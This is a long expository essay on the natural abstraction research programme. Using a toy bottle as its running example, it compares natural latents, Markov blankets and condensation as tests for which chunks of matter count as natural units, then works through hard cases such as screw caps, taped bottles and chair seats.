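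Some sets of parts have no natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of three flips of a coin with an unknown bias. Knowing the bias makes the flips independent, but no single flip reveals it. A flip has only two outcomes, so any latent that the first flip reveals must be either a constant or equivalent to that flip's result. A constant leaves the flips dependent. The other two flips don't reveal the first flip's result, and knowing that result doesn't make them independent of each other.

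Two parts, X₁ and X₂, have an exact natural latent only if some function of X₁ always equals some function of X₂, and the parts are independent given that shared value. The equality makes some combinations impossible, so if one half of a bottle is by the window, the other half can't be by the door. Wentworth and Lorell point out that if every combination has nonzero probability, an exact natural latent exists only when the parts are independent, and it then carries no information.

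*Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (June 2026) relates natural latents to two older measures from information theory. Gács and Körner's common information is the entropy of the largest quantity that two people can each calculate with certainty from their own observations. Wyner's is the least information that a latent must carry about both observations for them to be independent once the latent is known. An exact natural latent exists only when the two measures are equal. Noise usually makes every combination of observations possible, which reduces Gács and Körner's measure to 0. For example, if Alice sees a fair bit and Bob sees a copy that is replaced by a new random bit one time in a hundred, the mutual information falls only from 1 bit to 0.955, but Gács and Körner's measure falls from 1 to 0.

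This would be fatal if the theory needed exact latents, so what matters is how small the errors can be. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (July 2026) derives a rule that holds for any two observations and any latent:

$$I(\Lambda;X_2 \mid X_1) + I(\Lambda;X_1 \mid X_2) = I(\Lambda;X_1,X_2) - I(X_1;X_2) + I(X_1;X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

The left side is the total redundancy error, and the last term on the right is the mediation error. For the two halves of the toy bottle and its pose, the right side is 4.82 − 3.82 + 0, or 1 bit, so each half has a redundancy error of half a bit. When the quantities follow bell curves, no exact mediator has a lower total. If we allow some mediation error, we can reduce the largest of the three errors to about 0.21 bits, but no further.

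This minimum doesn't vanish as the halves become more informative, because combining two equally good measurements always halves the variance of one, which provides half a bit of information. In the toy model, either half locates the bottle to within about 0.5 millimetres, and both together to within about 0.35. If each half located it to within a nanometre, the missing half bit would be the difference between 1 nanometre and 0.7. The essay correctly concludes that two observers with different views never hold exactly the same concept, but for a bottle they disagree only about the last digit of its position.

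### Can we always calculate the latent from the parts?

A stochastic latent may contain irrelevant noise, such as the result of a coin flip in another room. Two observers' stochastic natural latents can therefore differ, even though they carry the same information about the parts. *Approximately deterministic natural latents* adds that deterministic natural latents are approximately unique. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists that is nearly as good.

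*(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* presented a proof in August 2025, but Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found an invalid step in it. *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (January 2026) describes counterexamples in which the error in that step has no upper limit, though numerical evidence still favoured the conjecture.

In August 2026, after about a month of work with language models, Lorell published a new proof in *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*, and the proof checker Lean has verified the proof. A latent's total error here is the sum of its two redundancy errors and its mediation error. For any two observations with finitely many values, there is a deterministic latent whose total error is at most 1,771 times that of any stochastic latent. Other researchers soon brought this factor below 7,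 proved that it must be greater than 2, and extended the result to any number of observations.

A stricter version of the conjecture is false. It would require the deterministic latent to mediate at least as well as the stochastic one, and would limit only its redundancy error. In the counterexample, a stochastic latent reveals X₁ one time in a thousand and otherwise reveals nothing, which slightly improves mediation and gives it a tiny redundancy error. A deterministic latent can't randomize in this way, and its redundancy error must be a thousand times larger for it to mediate as well.

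The constant matters in practice, because a constant of 7 is too large to give a useful guarantee for the toy bottle. When the bottle's two halves are recorded to some fine but finite precision, the smallest total error of a stochastic latent is about 0.62 bits, so some deterministic latent must have an error of at most 4.3 bits. But a latent that is always the same has a total error of only 3.82 bits, because it leaves all the shared information unexplained and has no redundancy error. The guarantee is informative for a real bottle, whose halves determine each other's positions far more precisely and so share many more bits.

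### Observers who almost agree

The translation theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (June 2024) shows that the theorem's conclusion may not hold if their predictions are only nearly the same. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are strings of a million random bits. Alice is almost sure that X₂ is a copy of X₁, and Bob is almost sure that the strings are independent. Each gives the other's theory a probability of 1 in 2⁵⁰.

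Only about 50 bits of evidence would persuade either Alice or Bob of the other's view. Yet Alice has a natural latent of a million bits, the string itself, while Bob's is empty. Both latents have errors of about a billionth of a bit, so we can't dismiss either as a poor approximation.

The essay considers three repairs: measuring the distance between predictions differently, requiring latents to survive small changes of belief, or having both observers approximate a single true distribution. An addition from July 2024 bounds the disagreement for latents drawn at random from what the other parts imply, but the bound gets weaker as the number of parts grows. *A robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural* (August 2024) partly provides the second repair by showing that if a latent stays natural over a mixture of theories as their weights change, it is natural under each theory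 separately.

A commenter doubted that there was anything to repair, since a short message can rightly change how we divide up a system. The bottle example supports this view. Suppose Alice is almost sure that a bottle is whole, and Bob is almost sure that someone has sawn it in two and stood the halves together. They should disagree about whether the halves share a pose. Looking for a cut could settle the question, and it would be odd if a theory of units implied the same answer for both of them before they looked. The counterexample still shows that similar predictions alone don't guarantee similar concepts.

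### Information that no single part holds

Strong redundancy requires that we can learn the latent from each part alone, but some information about a chunk is synergistic, meaning we can learn it only by looking at several parts together. The simplest example is whether two random bits match. We need both bits to know, and seeing just one gives us no information about the answer.

*Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1* raises a problem for natural latents. We can't tell from any single atom of a dog that it belongs to a dog. In another of the paper's examples, eight adjacent squares light up on a 100-by-100 grid. Their shape is a fact about the whole grid, and we can learn practically nothing about it from one square.

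The bottle's orientation is also like this. We can't tell which way the bottle is facing from the position of one atom. A larger piece of plastic has an orientation, but the smaller the piece, the less precisely we can measure it. If we can locate marks to within a hundredth of a millimetre, two marks a millimetre apart give a direction to within about 0.8 degrees, while two marks 20 centimetres apart, at the top and bottom of the bottle, give it to within 0.004 degrees. Wentworth and Lorell's account of the chair works because they treat its parts as pieces large enough to have their own orientations.

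The essay proposes adding each synergistic fact to the list of variables and then looking for shared information as before. It acknowledges that this counts some information twice, since two random bits contain 2 bits of information, but a list that also includes whether they match has three entries of 1 bit each. Another suggestion is a condition between the strong and weak forms, such as requiring most random samples of 2 per cent of the atoms to reveal the latent. That would be enough for a bottle, because a random 2 per cent of its atoms would be spread over the whole wall and would give its orientation very precisely. It fails as a general definition, because one can hide information in large variables so that any 2 per cent of them reveal it but no single one does.

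*Why Care About Natural Latents?* describes natural latents as a low-level tool and predicts that everyday concepts such as cars and trees will need structures built from several of them. The chair is a small example, since it has one latent over space and another over time.

### Which variables, and which observers

An earlier theorem by Wentworth describes what survives when we repeatedly resample one variable given the others. It holds only for infinitely many variables, so it does not apply to the finitely many windows in a town or patches in a bottle. Natural latents avoid this problem because their theorems hold for as few as two parts and include explicit error terms.

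Natural latents are still open to Chan, Lang and Jenner's objection that such definitions depend on how we describe the system. If we describe the toy bottle by its average position and its parts' deviations from that average, the natural latent between these two variables is empty. The pose appears only if each variable describes one place. We are therefore making a substantial assumption when we say that Alice and Bob agree on how to divide their observations, even if two observers with bodies and eyes would have good reason to start with places.

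Mediation also depends on what an observer can calculate. A commenter on Wentworth and Lorell's mathematics imagined a closed room that was once warmer on one side and is now at an even temperature. We would treat two distant regions of the air as independent given the temperature and pressure. But if the laws of physics are deterministic, a computer of unlimited power could use the room's history to find much more information that the regions share. Similarly, a knock last week set both halves of the bottle vibrating, and in principle the traces remain in the motion of the atoms. The pose mediates between the halves only for observers who can't follow those traces, including every person and any computer anyone could build.

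## Markov blankets and condensation: two other formal tests

Natural latents identify what a group of parts shares, but someone has to choose the group first. Two other formal ideas might provide a way to choose it. Markov blankets look like a mathematical definition of a boundary, and condensation assigns each latent to a particular set of observations.

### Every chunk has a Markov blanket

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets in 1988, in his work on reasoning with probabilities. A chunk's Markov blanket is the smallest set of outside variables that, once we know them, makes the chunk independent of everything else. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) adapts Pearl's example of a burglar alarm. A burglar, a cat or a power surge can set the alarm off, and a neighbour called John phones the owner if he hears it. John has tinnitus,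 so he sometimes phones when the alarm is silent. Once we know the state of the alarm and of John's tinnitus, knowing about the burglar, the cat or the power surge doesn't help us predict whether he will phone, so the alarm and the tinnitus are the Markov blanket of his call.

In a network of causes and effects like this one, a variable's blanket consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. On a grid where only neighbours interact, the blanket is the variable's neighbours. In a 10 by 10 grid of the tiny magnets in the Ising model, a magnet away from the edge has a blanket of four. At a temperature of 2 J/k, if all four point up, the magnet points up with a probability of about 98 per cent, however the other 95 point.

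Suppose the grid represents a bottle and each site is a piece of plastic. The left half is five columns, or 50 sites. Its blanket is the 10 sites just across the cut. Once we know their states, learning the states of the 40 sites further right gives us no more information about the left half. If nothing outside the grid interacts with it, the whole grid has an empty blanket.

Every chunk has a blanket, if only because we could include everything outside it, so having one can't make a chunk a natural unit. For example, if we colour the grid like a chessboard, the blanket of the 50 black sites is the 50 white ones. Having a small blanket isn't enough either, since a single site in the corner has a blanket of only two sites and isn't a natural unit.

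A blanket does show where to look for shared information. If L is the left half, B its blanket and R the rest of the grid, then

$$I(L;B,R) = I(L;B) + I(L;R \mid B) = I(L;B)$$

because L and R are independent given B. All the information that the half shares with the outside is therefore information that it shares with its blanket. To find out whether the cut is a good boundary, we still have to measure how much that is.

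### Friston's blankets and the objection to them

The neuroscientist Karl Friston gives blankets a much larger role. His free energy principle is a mathematical account of how living things and other self-organising systems persist. On this account, a thing exists as long as it maintains a blanket between its internal states and the outside world. A cell's membrane is the usual example. Friston divides the blanket into sensory states, which the outside world affects directly, and active states, through which the thing typically affects the outside world.

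Friston's main illustration is a simulation he published in 2013. Particles that affect one another only at short range move through a thick fluid and end up as a blob. Friston recorded which particles had electrochemical effects on which others, chose the eight most densely connected as the internal states, and traced their blanket. The blanket particles surrounded the eight like a membrane. Bruineberg and colleagues find this unsurprising, since the particles are crowded together and their forces are short-range. They add that a different threshold for counting two particles as connected would have changed the network, and that Friston left out the Newtonian forces between particles without explaining why.

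For the bottle, the difficulty is that someone has to choose the internal states before tracing the blanket. If we choose a block of two by four sites in the middle of the grid, its blanket is the 12 sites next to it, all of them inside the bottle. Requiring the blanket to persist doesn't help, because the same 10 sites shield the bottle's left half for as long as the bottle is intact.

Bruineberg and colleagues' main objection is that Friston and his followers mistake a feature of their models for a feature of the world. They compare this to thinking that the contour lines on a map are on the mountain itself. They call the modelling tool a "Pearl blanket" and the supposed physical boundary a "Friston blanket", and argue that one can't infer the second from the first without further philosophical premises.

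They also argue that a variable's blanket depends on which model we choose. For example, the toy bottle from the earlier sections has eight parts that share one position. If the model has variables only for the parts, the blanket of the left half is the four parts on the right, since each adds a little information. If we add a variable for the position of the whole bottle, the blanket shrinks to that one variable. Both models describe the same bottle and make the same predictions about its parts.

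A blanket can also include things that are plainly not part of the object. The spinal neurons involved in the knee-jerk reflex fire when a doctor's hammer strikes the tendon, and also when the patient's brain sends a command to kick. The hammer and the command both cause this firing, so the hammer is in the command's blanket. Bruineberg and colleagues point out that if blankets were the boundaries of agents, the doctor's hammer would be part of the patient's boundary.

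Defenders of the larger claim have answered in several ways. Maxwell Ramstead and others (2019) argue that blankets result from a system's own dynamics, so that biological systems produce their own boundaries. Ramstead (2021), in *The empire strikes back*, questions the distinction between the two kinds of blanket. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, accept that using a modelling tool to make claims about what exists is dangerous, but they think the two readings lie on a continuum. Friston (2022), in *Maps and territories, smoke, and mirrors*, discusses whether any one blanket is privileged.

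Even if Markov blankets are real and result from physical dynamics, the dynamics of solid plastic give the bottle's left half a blanket too, so the blanket test doesn't rule out the left half as a natural unit. The two boundary conditions in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* don't rule it out either, because the left half meets both.

### Moving the chunk somewhere else

A commenter on Wentworth's *Three Kinds Of Ontological Foundations* suggested making blankets more selective by requiring that the predictions we make about an object across its blanket stay similar when the object moves through space and time. The commenter hoped this would explain both how one object persists and how two things can be instances of the same object.

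The proposal is only a sketch, and whether the left half passes depends on what moves. If someone carries the whole bottle into another room, the right half goes along, and we can predict the left half from the sites across the cut exactly as before, so the left half passes. If an object has to move without its surroundings, the whole bottle still passes, because it responds to a push in the same way on a table as on a shelf. The left half fails this version, because moving it alone requires sawing the bottle in two, and our old predictions fail once air replaces the 10 sites that used to fix the half's position.

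The second reading seems closer to what people mean by moving an object. But it still allows the bottle and table together to count as one object, since people can carry the table into the next room with the bottle on it, and the pair will behave there as it did before.

### How condensation organises information

Sam Eisenstat, a researcher on the mathematics of concepts, introduced condensation in a 2025 paper. Demski (2025) explains it in *Condensation* by contrasting it with compression. A compressed file is as short as possible, but a reader usually has to unpack all of it to answer any question about its contents. Condensation organises information so that people can answer many different questions while reading as little as possible.

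Demski imagines an information desk with a shelf of notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. A visitor asks one or more questions, and the clerk must fetch every notebook tagged with any of them. The less text those notebooks contain in total, the better. If fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations, the equations should go in a separate notebook with both tags. Otherwise the clerk has to fetch the same material twice for a visitor who asks about both subjects.

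In the mathematical version, the notebooks are latents and the questions are about observations. Each latent has a scope, which is the set of observations it is about. The latents whose scope includes an observation must together be enough to reconstruct it. If Λ_A is the latent with scope A, the cost of a question about a set of observations S is

$$\text{score}(S) = \sum_{A \cap S \neq \varnothing} H(\Lambda_A \mid \Lambda_{\supset A}) \;\ge\; H(X_S)$$

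The sum covers every latent whose scope overlaps S. Each latent adds only the bits that we don't already know from Λ_{⊃A}, the latents with larger scopes that contain A. The sum is never less than the entropy of the observations. If it equals that entropy for every S, the arrangement is a perfect condensation.

Kirchner (2026) works through a small example in *Elementary condensation*. A coin flip picks a topic, animals or tools, and each of three words is then chosen from two on that topic, such as "cat" and "dog". The topic is one bit of information, and each word choice adds another. If the topic's scope is all three words, answering a question about the first two takes 3 bits, the minimum. If its scope is only the second and third words, another copy of the topic has to be stored with the first word, and the same question takes 4 bits. Giving a shared fact too small a scope therefore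 adds bits to any question that extends beyond that scope.

### What two good arrangements have in common

Eisenstat proved that if two perfect condensations describe the same observations, then for any scope A, the latents in one whose scopes equal or contain A together determine the corresponding latents in the other, and vice versa. Each scope therefore adds the same number of bits of new information to the larger scopes containing it in both condensations. If the condensations are only nearly perfect, some information may have moved into neighbouring scopes, and a more general theorem limits how much the two can differ.

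*A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) shows that the agreement Wentworth and Lorell proved between natural latents is a special case. One can also use any good condensation to construct a natural latent, in the weak sense, for any subset of the observations, by collecting the latents that contribute to more than one observation in that subset. This explains why the left half of a bottle has a natural latent. The latents collected for the left half include some whose scope extends far beyond it.

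A perfect condensation doesn't always exist. For example, there is none for two random bits and a third that records whether they match. Each of the three needs its own 1-bit latent, so answering a question about all of them requires 3 bits, although their joint entropy is only 2 bits. Demski also warns that sometimes even an approximately perfect condensation is impossible.

### Does the pose belong to the bottle or to its half?

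We can apply Eisenstat's theory to a simplified bottle. Suppose the bottle has eight parts and stands in one of eight equally likely places, so specifying its position takes 3 bits. Position is the only part of its pose that varies. Each part reveals the position and has 1 bit of jitter of its own. A table beside the bottle has eight parts of the same kind and moves independently. We can compare three arrangements of this information by how many bits each requires us to read to answer three questions.

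| Scope of the shared latents | One part of the bottle (bits) | One part from each half of the bottle (bits) | One part of the bottle and one of the table (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole bottle; the whole table | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| Each half of the bottle; the whole table | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Bottle and table together | 7 | 8 | 8 |

The first arrangement requires reading the fewest possible bits for these questions and for every other. The second keeps a separate copy of the bottle's position for each half, so any question that spans the cut requires reading 3 extra bits. The third combines the positions of the bottle and the table in a single 6-bit latent, so a question about only the bottle requires reading about the table too. Leaving one end part out of the bottle's scope also means reading extra bits, because that part then needs its own copy of the position.

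Condensation therefore attaches the pose to all of the bottle's parts and nothing else. However, we could also add a second copy of the position with only the left half as its scope. The whole-bottle latent already determines this copy, so the copy adds no information and the condensation can still be perfect. A better criterion is that a chunk is a unit if its scope adds bits that larger scopes don't. The whole bottle adds 3 bits, the left half adds none, and neither do the bottle and table taken together. By the agreement theorem, every perfect condensation gives the same figures.

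At least in the simplified example, this selects the chunks, which natural latents don't do. It also handles a case where the test of complete rigid chunks failed. When a screw cap turns on the neck of a bottle, all the parts of the cap share its angle, and the rest of the bottle doesn't. The angle is new information whose scope is the cap, so the cap counts as a unit within a unit. A mug's handle has no movement of its own, so it doesn't count as a unit, and neither does the left half of a bottle.

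### Real bottles and noisy parts

We can infer the pose only approximately from real parts, which raises the cost. The 2026 essay *Relating almost perfect condensation conditions* divides the excess cost into two components: dependence among the latents that the larger latents don't explain, and uncertainty about the latents that remains after we have seen the observations in question.

We can calculate this excess for the toy bottle from the earlier sections. If we round the position to the nearest millimetre and give it the whole bottle as its scope, the excess over the minimum is about 2.1 bits for a question about one part, nearly all of it because one part doesn't quite determine the position. For a question about all eight parts, the excess is only about 1 bit. Without any shared latent, it is 0 for one part and about 22 bits for all eight. Giving each half its own copy of the position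 adds about 5.4 bits to the excess for every question that spans the cut.

So the halves still do badly, but the choice between one shared latent and none now depends on how often people ask about several parts at once. Demski finds it hard to justify assuming that they do, except by the results. The assumption seems reasonable for bottles, because someone reaching for one usually needs to know where both sides are.

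A bottle's orientation is harder to accommodate, because no single atom reveals it. Eisenstat (2026), in *Research directions in condensation*, describes a looser condition, "almost perfect condensation", under which any sufficiently large group of observations within a latent's scope must reveal that latent. He notes that many measurements close together can give less information about a shape than the same number spread out, and suggests judging a group by how well it covers the region. That suits orientation, because widely spaced marks reveal it best.

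The looser condition may still be too strict for visual scenes. Eisenstat considers a tree whose position and orientation form one latent with a large scope, while its branches have latents with smaller scopes. If the branches are nearly as large as the tree, we may need to look at a branch to know the tree's rough shape, and the two latents are hard to separate. He suspects that the colours at different points of a visual scene often have no almost perfect condensation.

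He also discusses a random walk, which has the same mathematics as a loose chain. One can divide the walk at some point, use the position there as a latent, and then divide each piece again in the same way. Someone who chose different points would get different latents, and it would take a few of one person's latents to work out one of the other's. Observers could therefore translate between their descriptions of a chain without agreeing on where its segments begin, whereas the parts of a rigid bottle all give information about the same latent.

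### Which observations to start from

Condensation is a way to choose among sets of observations, but someone has to supply the observations. Kirchner divides text by word position and notes that dividing it by grammatical phrase would give different scopes. Demski thinks it is best to treat the starting variables as questions that interest us. Suppose the observations included the colour of each part, and a factory coloured the two halves of its bottles independently. The colour of the left half would be new information with the left half as its scope, so the half would count as a unit by the criterion above.

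In *Condensation and relevance* (2026), Demski compares the record of scopes to a library's card catalogue, but the theory includes no general method for compiling that record. Kirchner tried assigning each feature of a small language model the words it shares information with. This is much like collecting every part that reveals the pose, and it gave the correct scope in the three-word example. An alternative method, deleting the feature and seeing which of the model's predictions got worse, missed the first word because the model has to predict that word before it has any information about the topic.

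Kirchner also tested the score on artificial data with eight positions and seven hidden facts: one about all eight positions, two about halves and four about pairs. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activity into features of which only a few are active at once, came 86 per cent of the way to the best possible score. The halves in this data were worth finding because each had a fact of its own. Kirchner didn't test whether two good arrangements would agree, which is the most important claim for natural units.

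### The tests side by side

The table shows the results of the main tests for an intact bottle and a physical table that move independently, based only on their positions and movements. "Yes" means that the chunk passes.

| Test | Bottle | Left half | Bottle and table |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is rigid, with six degrees of freedom | Yes | Yes | No |
| It is rigid, and nothing outside is rigidly attached to it | Yes | No | No |
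| It shares little information across its boundary | Yes | No | Yes |
| It shares more information across every internal cut than across its boundary | Yes | No | No |
| Its parts have a natural latent, with strong redundancy | Yes | Yes | No |
| Its parts have such a latent, and no part outside reveals it | Yes | No | No |
| It has a Markov blanket | Yes, an empty one | Yes | Yes, an empty one |
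| It behaves the same when it moves without its surroundings | Yes | No | Yes |
| In a condensation, its scope adds new information | Yes | No | No |

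## Hard cases, and how far boundaries depend on the question asked

An intact bottle that moves independently of other things is the easiest case. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, an essay by a newcomer to the programme, criticises the programme for relying on the same few examples, such as gases and dogs. It proposes trying every new piece of theory on a fixed list of examples, as programmers rerun the same tests after each change to their code. The first list includes a particular ball, oranges, a dog called Fido and monogamy, but no parts of objects yet.

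Seven cases close to the bottle can fill that gap. The main test is again whether a chunk shares more information across every internal cut than across its boundary. The numbers come from the same toy bottle, which has eight parts in a row. The parts share a position that varies by about 10 millimetres, and each part jitters by about 1 millimetre.

### Caps, squeezes, tape and saws

Suppose two of the bottle's eight parts form a screw cap. The cap fails if we consider only position, because its two parts share 2.83 bits with each other, while the cap shares 3.62 bits with the rest of the bottle. But a loose cap can also face in any direction. If that direction can be read from each part to within about a degree, the two parts share another 5.94 bits, none of which they share with the rest of the bottle. They then share about 8.8 bits in total, so the cap passes, as it did under condensation.

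Tightening the cap fixes its direction relative to the bottle. The information across the cap's boundary rises to about 10.4 bits, and the cap fails the test again. People still call it a cap because they expect someone to open the bottle. The cap passes if the calculation covers the whole week, including the opening.

A squeezed bottle also passes, but its summary must include the squeeze as well as the position. When someone presses the sides together, the round wall becomes an oval, and each part moves towards the middle in proportion to its distance from it. If the outermost parts move by about 5 millimetres, the left half shares 4.10 bits with the right half, up from 3.82, because the halves now have both position and squeeze in common. They still share 2.24 bits once we know the position, so position alone no longer mediates between them. We also can't tell from a single part whether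 the bottle has shifted or been squeezed, so the natural latent exists only over larger pieces.

The result is different if someone crushes the bottle so badly that it folds down the middle like a book. If each half stays stiff and moves about 5 millimetres in the opposite direction to the other, the halves share only 0.32 bits of information, while any cut through one half separates parts that share at least 3.28 bits. Each half is then a unit within the bottle.

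If someone tapes two bottles together so tightly that neither can shift against the other, they share 4.32 bits. When a single bottle is divided where its two parts share the least information, those parts share only 3.23 bits, so the pair passes the test and each bottle alone does not. With about 0.9 millimetres of play in the tape, the two amounts are equal, and with more play each bottle passes as well. At 5 millimetres, the bottles share only 1.15 bits. The tightly taped pair is the clearest departure from ordinary judgement so far, since everyone would count two bottles however tight the tape. People also know that each bottle has its own neck and contents, and that tape comes off.

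Sawing a bottle in two reverses this process. The left half starts with 3.82 bits across its boundary and 3.12 bits across the internal cut that has the fewest. As the saw advances, the halves begin to move relative to each other.

| Play between the halves (mm) | Information across the left half's boundary (bits) | Does the left half pass? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.82 | No |
| 0.5 | 3.53 | No |
| 1 | 3.04 | Yes |
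| 3 | 1.76 | Yes |
| 10 | 0.50 | Yes |

The half becomes a unit at about 0.9 millimetres of play, which is close to the jitter of a single part. In a real bottle this happens well before the last of the plastic is cut. Suppose the saw has cut down from the mouth through both walls, so that only the base joins the halves, along a strip 70 millimetres long and 0.3 millimetres thick. If someone holds the bottle sideways by one half, the other half's weight bends the join enough to move its far end by about 5 millimetres, even if the plastic bends only within a strip a millimetre wide. For a while, both the bottle and its halves are units. This seems right, because someone handling the bottle then would have to think about both.

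### Water and air

If we consider only position, a full, sealed bottle is one unit with the water inside it, because we can work out where the water is from the position of any piece of the plastic. If someone then pours the water into a jug, the water and the bottle can move separately, so each can count as a unit over a period that includes the pouring. People think of the water as a separate thing even while the bottle is sealed, probably because they have pouring in mind.

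Temperature gives a different reason to group the water together. Conduction alone shrinks temperature differences inside the water by nearly two-thirds in about 25 minutes, and currents speed this up. The difference between the water and a room of still air takes about 1.7 hours to shrink by the same fraction, so the water becomes uniform in temperature before it reaches room temperature. The thin plastic stays close to the water's temperature, so the boundary of this unit is again the outer surface of the bottle.

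A cubic metre of air in the middle of a room is not a natural unit, for much the same reason that the left half of a bottle is not. Wentworth and Lorell point out that temperature is a natural latent over well-separated regions of a gas at equilibrium. Regions inside and outside the cube share this latent, so if we collect every part that reveals the temperature, we get all the air in the room. Following the molecules instead doesn't help, because a draught of 10 centimetres per second carries them out of the cube in about ten seconds.

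Some regions of air are better candidates for natural units. In the AXRP interview, Filan imagined a house with two directional antennas, one transmitting *The Simpsons* and the other the heart rates of everyone inside. Wentworth replied that the episode would be an abstraction localised to a cone of air leading away from the house. The signal is present throughout the cone but not in the air beside it, so the cone has a boundary even though nothing solid marks it. The molecules in the cone change constantly, so the unit is the signal's path rather than a body of air.

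### Seats and handles

The seat of a chair moulded in one piece has a name, and people recognise it at once, but by the tests based on movement it is no better a unit than the chair's left half. The seat shares the chair's position and orientation, which can be determined just as well from the back or legs.

Answering a reader who raised this example, Wentworth suggested that the chair is the natural object and that people keep track of the seat by its relation to the chair. If the chair changed shape drastically, there might be no good answer to which part was the seat, unless the seat was a separate piece to begin with. His suggestion explains how people can keep track of the seat from day to day, but they could keep track of the left half of the chair in the same way, so it doesn't explain why they have a word only for the seat.

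The obvious explanation is that people sit on the seat. We can include this in the calculation by adding the sitters to the world we describe. If someone uses the chair about half the time, the warmth of any patch of the seat is evidence of whether anyone has sat there recently. Patches of the seat can share up to 1 bit about this, while the legs stay cool either way, so their temperature gives no information about it. In the terms of condensation, whether someone has sat there recently is a fact whose scope is the seat. But the scope depends on what we measure. The legs carry the sitter's weight, so if we measured strain instead of temperature, the scope of the same fact would be the whole chair.

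A new chair in a shop has a seat before anyone has sat on it. People identify the seat from its shape and from what they know about other chairs, so its boundary comes partly from the kind of object it belongs to. But that kind may itself depend on use. A commenter on *A Test Suite for Concepts* worried that rocking chairs, stools and aeroplane seats have little in common except that one person can sit on them, which makes them a different sort of category from dogs or gases.

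Functional parts, such as the seat of a chair, are not arbitrary. Anyone who wants to predict where people will put their weight, or where a chair will wear out, needs to know about seats, even if they never sit down themselves. But this depends on people as well as chairs. A physicist who examined one chair and knew nothing about human bodies would have no reason to pick out the seat, and the same is true of many other parts named for what people do with them.

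### Does the observer choose the boundary?

A more general objection is that all boundaries are like this. In the philosophy forum thread *Is there any physical basis for what constitutes a 'thing' or 'object'?*, noAxioms (2024) considers a pipe with one long half painted blue and the other red, and concludes that what counts as an object is entirely a matter of convention. No real device could find an object's edges just by being near it. Such devices exist only in science fiction, like the phaser in *Star Trek* that makes a man and his clothes vanish but leaves the ground beneath him.

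noAxioms also appeals to Galileo's argument about falling weights. If heavier objects fell faster, two weights would fall faster once someone tied them together, and their speed would show whether they had become one object. In fact they fall at the same rate either way, so this test of where objects end fails.

But other physical tests succeed. A device that pushed one spot on the painted pipe would detect movement in both halves but not in the floor. It could also distinguish two weights on a rigid rod from two weights on a slack thread. People choose by convention which of these results to name, but their choice doesn't affect what moves when someone pushes the pipe.

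Another participant in the thread quotes Ludwig Wittgenstein, who thought it senseless to ask whether a chair is composite until we have said what kind of complexity we mean. Someone who asks for a broom isn't thinking about a broomstick and a brush, though the broom consists of both. Wittgenstein's point is compatible with natural units. Once we say that we are asking about movement, we can answer whether the broomstick and brush form one unit, and the answer may be different if the brush is loose.

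*Abstractions are not Natural* makes the strongest case that goals determine the boundaries. Its example is a game on a 6-by-6 board of pixels, each black or white at random, in which a player moves a cursor and flips pixels. One system scores points for black pixels in the top half and white ones in the bottom half. A second, otherwise identical system scores points for white pixels around the rim and black ones in the central 4-by-4 square. Both have to use short programs, so neither can list the right move for every pixel. According to the essay, the first system will form a concept of the top half and the second a concept of the rim.

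That prediction is plausible, but the game leaves out what makes a bottle a unit. Anyone who moves the left half of a bottle also moves the right half, whatever they are trying to achieve. In the game, the pixels start out independent, and flipping one does nothing to the others. Every group of pixels therefore shares 0 bits of information with the rest, and only the scoring rule gives a reason to prefer one of the roughly 69 billion possible groups.

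A commenter adds that if both systems played on the same board, each would need the other's concepts to predict the other's moves. Similarly, the concept of a chair's seat is useful to someone who never sits, because it helps them predict what people who do sit will do. A system that played alone for the top half would still have no use for the rim.

Wentworth replied to the essay that any environment has a specific, discrete set of natural abstractions. A narrow system may use only some of them, but a very capable, general-purpose one will be able to use nearly all. In his view, reasoning has to use natural abstractions to be both efficient and correct. A system could reason without them, for example by simulating every particle, but that would take an enormous amount of computation, and using concepts that didn't match the world would lead to mistakes. Similarly, he has said that people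 may think of a flower as one thing, as petals and leaves, or as cells, depending on the problem, but that they choose from a limited set of good boundaries.

That limit leaves an observer who is tracking movement with only two or three boundaries to choose from. The toy bottle and its table have sixteen parts, which form 65,519 different groups of two or more. If the two objects move independently, the only groups that pass the comparison test are the bottle and the table. If the bottle stands on the table and moves with it, the bottle and table together also pass.

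Other purposes often change the summary without changing the boundary. Someone who studies the sound of a struck bottle needs to know how strongly it vibrates in each of its modes, the patterns in which it can ring. A flat sheet with the bottle's area and thickness has roughly 3,500 modes in the range of human hearing, so this summary is far longer than the six numbers of a pose. But the vibrations cross the imaginary plane between the halves as easily as they cross any other part of the wall, so the left half has no modes of its own unless someone cuts it off.

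Stress near a crack is a better example for the objection. If r is the distance from the tip of the crack, the stress close to the tip is proportional to

$$\frac{K}{\sqrt{2\pi r}}$$

where K is a single number that depends on the load and the length of the crack. An engineer can predict whether the crack will grow from K, without the bottle's pose. The formula works well within about a tenth of the crack's length from the tip and gradually becomes less accurate further out. The region it describes therefore has a clear centre but no sharp edge, and its size depends on how much error the engineer will accept. Any engineer who studied the crack would still need K or something equivalent to it, so purpose determines the size of the region more than the choice of summary.

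Wentworth imagines a culture with a word for the sunny half of a flower. That boundary depends on both the culture's purposes and physics. If one half regularly gets more sun, the sunlight makes its cells warmer, and they lose more water than the other cells do. Where all sides got equal sun, the word would be much less useful.

These examples show a weakness in Wentworth's reply. For any one quantity, such as position, few boundaries are good, and observers can't change which ones they are. But observers can choose the quantity, and each choice may add to the list of good boundaries. If we allowed any quantity, including colours painted on at random, the list could grow until it excluded very little. The limit on how many boundaries are good is informative only for quantities that matter for many purposes. Position is one of these, because whatever people want to do with a bottle, they usually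 have to pick it up first.

The reply could also become impossible to test if its defenders dismissed every system that lacked a concept as too narrow or too weak. But Wentworth says the hypothesis would be falsified if capable, general-purpose systems in the same environment failed to converge on the same concepts because their goals differed.

### Boundaries at different scales

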